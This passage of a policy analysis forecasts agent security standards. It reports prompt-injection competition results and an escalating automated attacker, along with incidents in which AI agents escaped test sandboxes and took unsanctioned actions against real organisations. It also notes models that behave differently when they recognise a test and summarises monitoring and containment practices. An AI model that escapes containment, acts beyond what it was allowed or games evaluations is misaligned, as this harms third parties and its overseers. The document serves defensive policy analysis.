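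The advantage is speed, since the July revision appeared 35 weeks after the previous one, less than the 38 weeks that ISO's comment and voting periods take at their default lengths. This improves safety when someone finds a hole in a protocol already in use. The protocol's history shows that a small group can quickly adopt a security rule its members favour, but this group has not had to adopt one that its members' employers opposed.

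### Agent2Agent

The Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to one another, whereas MCP connects an agent to tools. A travel-booking agent, for example, could use Agent2Agent to pass a hotel booking to the hotel chain's own agent. Google launched the protocol in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, and it later moved to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* lists AWS, Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP among the protocol's supporters.

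Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills and the permissions each skill needs. The card can carry a digital signature so that other agents can confirm which web domain it came from. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that since version 1.0 of the protocol, an agent can pause mid-task to ask for authorisation. This gives developers a standard way to require approval for a payment, but the protocol does not oblige them to use it.

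Agent2Agent is stricter than MCP about checking who is calling. According to *A2A Protocol*, a set of notes on version 1.0, agents in commercial use MUST encrypt their connections, and servers MUST authenticate every request according to the requirements on their cards. An agent whose card lists no requirements would seem to have little to check. As with MCP, authentication does not stop an agent that has valid credentials but bad instructions.

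Companies vote directly on Agent2Agent's steering committee. As of March 2026, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM each held one of its eight seats. The committee represents companies more openly than the MCP group does, but no single company has the power over Agent2Agent that Anthropic's two engineers have over MCP.

### IETF, W3C, ETSI and ISO/IEC

The older standards bodies have moved more slowly and chosen narrower subjects. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group, which Flanagan describes, is working on a way to let automated programs prove their identity to websites. The program signs each request with a private key, and the website checks the signature against the operator's public key. A shop could then admit a known company's shopping agent and block impostors. The group works by rough consensus, and its text will not be a standard until the IETF approves it.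 The signatures will help websites decide whom to let in, but will not show whether an attacker has hijacked a genuine agent.

W3C community groups have taken up agent protocols and a way for web pages to offer tools to an agent in the browser. Anyone can join a community group, and its reports are not W3C standards. A proposal would have to move to a working group to become one.

ETSI's European standard EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in general, not specifically for agents. It grew out of a British government code of practice. Some of its provisions use "shall", including one that limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs. National standards bodies vote on ETSI's European standards, so this is a consensus standard in the ordinary sense. The EU has not cited it under the AI Act, and companies may ignore it unless a customer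 or regulator asks for it.

ISO and IEC have worked on ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems. It is a guidance document, so companies could not be certified against it, unlike ISO/IEC 42001. Flanagan also lists IEEE, OASIS, the OpenID Foundation and the UN's telecommunications agency among the bodies working on AI. She finds less direct duplication among them than one might expect, but a company that dislikes one body's draft can still turn to another body.

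### NIST's initiative and the Open Secure AI Alliance

In early 2026 NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative through what was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) says the initiative aims to support industry-led standards and open protocols. NIST is therefore trying to influence other people's standards more than to write a compulsory one.

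NIST began by requesting information on threats specific to agents, human supervision, secure development and the monitoring of agents' actions, with comments due on 9 March. It also planned listening sessions in April with people from finance, health care and education. A separate concept paper proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing login and permission standards to agents, which bears directly on Tigera's complaint that agents have no identity of their own. By late October NIST staff had published the second post in a series on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

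None of this is binding. NIST takes comments but makes the final decision itself, so objectors can't vote to block a text or require NIST to resolve their objections. Pillsbury advises banks to take part anyway, because regulators and purchasing departments often adopt NIST's frameworks.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group whose supporters include Nvidia, introduced its SAFE guidelines and a set of open agent-security tools at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Kerravala (2026), in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*, welcomes the approach because companies can inspect open tools themselves. The guidelines are voluntary, and the alliance is a group of like-minded organisations that does not have to hear opponents of a rule.

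| Writer | Who decides | Type of body | Force of its agent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Chairs judge rough consensus among anyone who takes part | Consensus | Drafts |
| W3C | Members, for formal standards | Consensus, but agent work is at the community stage | Proposals |
| ETSI, ISO/IEC | National bodies vote on full standards | Consensus | Voluntary standard or guidance |
| NIST | The agency, after public comment | Government | Voluntary |
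| Model Context Protocol | Eight maintainers vote, and two of them hold a veto | Small group of engineers | Binding only on products that claim to conform |
| Agent2Agent | Eight companies | Small group of firms | Binding only on products that claim to conform |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | The alliance | Industry group | Voluntary |

### Ten practices for agents that get out of control

In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded to the summer's escapes by publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the federal government's new term for AI and has replaced "AI" in the name of NIST's centre.

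The agencies arrange ten voluntary practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting |
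| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly |

Under the first practice, developers should give an agent only the access its task requires, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and send the traffic through a monitored gateway. They should limit communication between agents, look for channels through which an agent could copy its own model, and build a way to stop it quickly. They should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the developers' security, an assumption about the product being tested that few official documents on software security have had to make.

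The practices are mainly for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though companies that deploy such agents may also use them. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes the emphasis on unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. According to a footnote, they treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so the definition excludes an agent hijacked by a malicious email. Hijacking can still count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, for which NIST has older guidance. The most detailed federal document on agent incidents is therefore mostly about agents that act on their own.

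The practices also leave each company to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and the agencies list severity scoring as an area for future work. The scores matter because some practices may not apply to less severe incidents. If an agent briefly reaches an outside server and does no damage, one company might call that a serious incident and another a near miss.

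The agencies recommend stricter monitoring than leading companies use now. They warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that the companies do almost exactly that, because their tests produce too much data for people to read. To follow the advice, companies would have to add human reviewers or conventional security controls. The agencies did not need the companies' votes to publish the advice, and the companies don't have to follow it.

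Under the practices, companies should also work with independent outside auditors. According to Johnson, critics have argued that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and have asked why the two companies don't use established security firms. The small groups know how these models behave, while incident response firms have far more experience of investigating break-ins. The practices don't specify which kind to use, and a company could hire both.

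Another objection, made by Parnes in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* (2026), an opinion piece for TechRadar, is that the playbook leaves the organisations that agents break into dangerously exposed. The practices ask companies to coordinate with affected parties and to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But a voluntary document can't give victims the right to see the agent's logs or to be told promptly about a break-in. Both still depend on laws, contracts, or the goodwill of the company whose agent got out.

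## What the earlier cases predict for five agent security requirements

If committees treat AI agents as they treated saws, power grids and web browsers, they will write binding rules where leading firms already comply and a tester can cheaply check the result. Otherwise they will write recommendations or ask for documents. The table applies this pattern to five requirements. A standard counts if it covers agents and is published by ISO, IEC, CEN, CENELEC, ETSI, the IETF, the W3C or an ANSI-accredited developer on or before 31 December 2028. The Model Context Protocol does not count, because two people can veto any change to it. The probabilities are rough judgements.

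| Requirement | Forecast | Probability | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark for resisting prompt injection | Standards ask developers to test, but none sets a maximum success rate for attacks | 90% | A standard with a maximum rate against a defined attacker |
| Human approval | Standards recommend approval or require software that can ask for it. None makes a person approve a defined class of actions | 75% | A binding clause that names the actions and does not let an automated check replace the person |
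| Minimum permissions and isolation | At least one standard binds developers to limit an agent's access to what its task needs, and lets them decide what that is | 75% | No binding clause, or one with fixed limits, such as a ban on open internet access |
| Identity and logs | At least one standard lets an agent prove who operates it. None makes operators open their logs to outside investigators | 75% | No identity standard, or a binding duty to give investigators access |
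| Incident reporting | Standards ask for an internal procedure. None adds its own duty to tell outsiders when an agent leaves a test environment | 85% | A binding duty to notify victims or an authority that goes beyond existing law |

### What applies if the committees agree on nothing

No US federal law sets security rules for agents. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models'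 unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if it were signed in June 2027, they would start in December 2028.

The European Commission already has some of these powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that agents got out of test environments. These powers cover models, while national authorities supervise most of the products built on them. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents blur this division and could delay intervention.

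Liability law adds some pressure. A revised EU directive makes producers liable for defective software that they put on the market after 9 December 2026, even if they were not negligent. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not a leak of private messages by itself. Insurers could require security tests as a condition of cover, as fire insurers did with sprinklers, or they could refuse to cover the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers that use these exclusions have no reason to ask for a standard that prevents the excluded losses.

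The fallback is therefore strongest for a few large companies whose most capable models escape from tests. It is weak in the everyday case where an email assistant obeys a stranger's message, so companies that sell such assistants lose little if a committee fails to agree.

### A pass mark for resisting prompt injection

Researchers can measure how often attackers hijack agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, NIST's AI centre and several AI companies. The 464 participants attacked 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, which covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this in its final reply to the user.

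Participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. They hijacked every model at least once, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by NIST's centre CAISI, reports that a model's capability did not reliably predict how well it resisted hijacking. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger 2025 contest that had collected 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, more than 60,000 of them successful.

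Sample size is less of an obstacle for agent security than for railway software. If about 300 independent attacks of a certain kind all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that such attacks succeed less than 1% of the time. But somebody has to decide which attacks to include, and that choice can completely change the result.

Anthropic's September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 programming tasks and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Claude Opus 5 without extra filters, 2.7% of the attempts succeeded. A stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts on the same tasks. Filters that scan incoming text cut the two rates to 0.4% and 18.2%. Both attackers had practised on the test tasks, which real criminals usually can't do, so the rates overstate the everyday danger.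 But the difference between the two attackers shows that a clause such as "attacks must succeed less than 5% of the time" has no definite meaning until the committee specifies the attacker.

The closest earlier case is UL's dispute over how fast a hand moves into a saw blade. The strength of the attacker would matter in the same way in an agent standard, because it determines which products pass.

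Companies would have a lot to gain or lose from the choice. On a fixed set of Gray Swan's attacks, with 15 tries each, Anthropic reports success rates of 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Opus 5. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. A 5% limit on that test would admit those two Claude models and exclude every rival in the comparison, which would put Anthropic in a position like SawStop's. The rivals could reasonably object that Opus 5 fails badly against the stronger attacker, and that Anthropic chose which results to publish, although Gray Swan ran the tests.

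Smaller choices in testing matter too. In *INFUSE* (2026), another test of hijacking, an AI judge rated the attack successful in 19.6% of attacked runs, while fixed checks put the rate at 15.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to do very well, at 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted most attacks, but its task score fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. A pass mark would have to include a minimum for useful work, or a developer could pass with an agent that gives up easily.

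Developers might also train agents specifically to pass the test. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of successful attacks may repeat the same one many times.

Leading firms do not yet have a common practice that a committee could write into a standard. VentureBeat compared them in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic published hijacking results for four kinds of agent, OpenAI and Meta for one each, and Google for none. So even requiring firms to publish results would change what some of them do.

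The comparison with saws breaks down because attackers change their methods. A hand speed that UL measured in 2014 is still realistic, but Dziemian and colleagues warn that fixed collections of attacks go out of date quickly, and they plan to renew their competition every quarter. A standard could refer to a test that someone else keeps up to date, which is the most likely way for the forecast to be wrong. But the committee would then be handing the real decision to the company that maintains the test, and firms that expected to fail it would object.

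It could also express the limit as a cost to the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates vary more than a hundredfold. The test covers users who misuse a model, not hijacking, but the same kind of measure might work for both.

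### Human approval before consequential actions

A rule that a person must approve risky actions protects nobody if the person doesn't read the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 97% of requests for permission. That rate alone doesn't show that users approve requests without reading them, since most requests are harmless. So Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

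An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that it would have allowed. Anthropic sells the product that includes the check. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so developers guarding a live database might do better than they did. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions also favored the automated check. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

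People do pay attention to some approval requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them but only 3% of requests for a single permission. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared whether they could undo an action and whether it matched their request. How closely they watched depended partly on time and fatigue. These findings support a rule limited to a few actions that are hard to reverse.

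Researchers have also started to compare approval designs. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four screens, two of which showed the same facts arranged differently. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approval of every action with automated review and with rules that users write in advance. The automated reviewer referred ten of 18 actions to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. With such methods, a committee could require that users of an approval screen catch, say, half of all dangerous requests, a threshold that ordinary permission requests in Anthropic's experiment would have missed by a wide margin.

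Leading firms are moving away from approval. Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October it announced the same for most of its apps. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, offers a similar mode. In an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 hijacking attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the check on, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's model in its own mode. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

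Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions is like fitting a table saw with a removable guard, because both protect only people who leave them in place. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Saw makers opposed replacing the guard with an automatic device that belonged to a competitor, but AI companies have built their own automatic safeguards and prefer them to approval. They therefore have reasons to oppose a strict approval rule, which would interrupt their customers and might protect them less well than those safeguards.

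A committee could still require a person to approve payments, because European law already requires customers to authenticate many electronic payments themselves. That possibility accounts for most of the remaining 25%.

### Minimum permissions and isolation

Isolation means running an agent where it can reach only approved files, programs and network addresses. Testers can check much of it directly by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside. Testing whether a clever agent could find a way out that nobody anticipated is harder. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on such tests. According to Help Net Security's November 2026 report on the same model, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened enclosure in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5.

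Both kinds of failure have happened. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, an evaluation partner had told the model that it had no internet access but had connected it by mistake. A simple connection test would have revealed this. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, which a checklist would probably have missed.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes strict isolation as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Some newer designs reduce the burden. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) covers a system for groups of agents that builds on a method called CaMeL, which fixes an agent's steps from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. An email can then supply information but cannot add a step. No attack succeeded on one benchmark, and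 on another the system completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than a system that protected each agent separately. Fixed steps suit routine work better than open-ended research, where the agent has to decide what to do next from what it reads.

Committees writing a clause for agents can build on existing work. ETSI's standard for AI systems already has a binding clause on minimum permissions, the Model Context Protocol ties each access token to one server, and Claude Code comes with an isolated mode. The leading firms would have to change little to comply.

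The grid's electronic security perimeter is the nearest precedent for limiting an agent's permissions to what its task needs. Power companies agreed to protect critical systems but at first chose for themselves which systems were critical. Agent developers will probably agree to limit permissions and then decide for themselves what each task needs. Two differences make a strict rule less likely for agents than for the grid. FERC sent the grid rules back for being too weak, but no regulator can do that with an agent standard. Power stations also stay the same for decades, while an agent may need a calendar in the morning and a bank account in the afternoon, so a committee could not easily replace the developer's judgement with fixed criteria.

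### Identity, and logs that outsiders can read

Testers can check the identity requirement by sending a website a request with a forged signature and seeing whether the site rejects it. They can check the logging requirement by having the agent take a hundred known actions and counting the log entries. The IETF is already working on signatures for automated programs, and large companies want them because shops and publishers block programs they can't identify. A standard will probably be published by the end of 2028, but it could be late, since the IETF's group on AI preferences has missed two deadlines.

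Outside access to logs is much more contentious, although it has proved its value. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found more transcripts, which the first search had missed, while gathering records for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Those transcripts included a fourth incident from January, about seven months earlier.

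Users can't do this work themselves. Dziemian and colleagues point out that most agent products show a history of the agent's actions, but these histories are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. The records may also be spread among the company that trained the model, the one that built the agent and the one that runs it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing gaps in what each of these companies knows.

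A duty to open logs to investigators would raise the objection that defeated the banks in the TLS 1.3 dispute, which was that any way in for a legitimate monitor also works for an illegitimate one. An email agent's log contains other people's messages, so privacy groups might side with the companies. But the banks wanted to weaken every client's connection, while an investigator can ask for a log afterwards and a court can limit what the investigator sees. A committee can therefore settle the format of the logs and leave access to contracts and the law. AI companies now choose which investigators get access, and they have little reason to give up that choice in a standard.

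### Reporting incidents

Companies have recently reported more than any standard requires. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nine days later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic described three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations, and encouraged other laboratories to search their own records. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

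Without a shared definition of an incident, one company might report those nine runs as nine incidents, another as one, and a third might call some of them near misses. A rule requiring companies to report incidents within three days of discovery would have let Anthropic's January incident go unreported until August, because nobody had found it. After the discovery, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, using its own model to review the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out, and found no other case as serious. A useful reporting rule would also have to require companies to search for incidents, which small developers might not be able to afford.

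Testers could check compliance with such a rule by planting a fake escape in a company's records and seeing whether the company reported it. Security teams run similar exercises on themselves, but a committee is unlikely to require an exercise that outsiders control.

Do Not Track is the closest precedent because companies set the key limits themselves, as they do under the federal practices on agent incidents. Advertisers stopped keeping their promises when nothing obliged them to continue. AI companies have more reason to keep reporting, because victims, researchers or the companies' own staff may reveal an escape anyway, and a company that discloses first can explain what it has fixed.

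Legislators have also begun to set reporting duties themselves. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But it counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, which would leave out break-ins like the summer's. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. If the Commission concludes from its investigations that the Act does apply to testing, a standard will probably repeat the legal duty, because committees have little reason to go further on their own.

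### The case against forecasting from old cases

These forecasts rest on a handful of disputes about saws, software and networks, and agents may differ from all of them.

Agent rules change faster than older standards did. But speed has helped mainly with rules their writers already wanted, such as the Model Context Protocol's limits on tokens, and publishing faster doesn't settle disagreements.

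Attackers who adapt make a fixed pass mark unreliable, which supports the first forecast, but they might undermine the others. Committees revise saw standards after years of injury statistics, whereas one widespread hijacking could harm thousands of people in a day and change what companies and legislators will accept. The 2003 blackout changed what they would accept for the power grid, though the first mandatory security standards took more than four years. An attack on the same scale in early 2027 would leave too little time for a comparable process before the end of 2028. An IETF group or a panel working under an explicit legislative threat could move faster, so the forecasts on approval and permissions are the most at risk of being wrong.

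AI could also reduce the labour of standards work. Automated attackers such as Gray Swan's can run thousands of attempts without a human operator, and models can draft clauses, compare comments and search logs on a scale that no committee could manage. This weakens the excuse that no test exists, although it doesn't settle which attacker to use or who may read the results. It also brings a problem that didn't arise with saws, because some models recognise when they are being tested. On LessWrong, cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewers found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could pass and still be unsafe in use. The risk is greatest for tests of whether agents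 leave their enclosures, because those tests examine the model's own conduct.

The strongest objection to these forecasts is that a few companies supply most of the leading agents. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default, the change reached new sessions on most of its plans within a week, without a ballot. Browser makers had similar power over encryption. If two or three AI companies adopted automated checks and strict isolation, a committee could make those measures compulsory with little resistance, and the third forecast would prove too cautious. But a company can loosen a default just as quickly, which a binding standard would prevent. Every forecast in the table could also come true while agents became much safer, because the companies improved their products without waiting for a committee.
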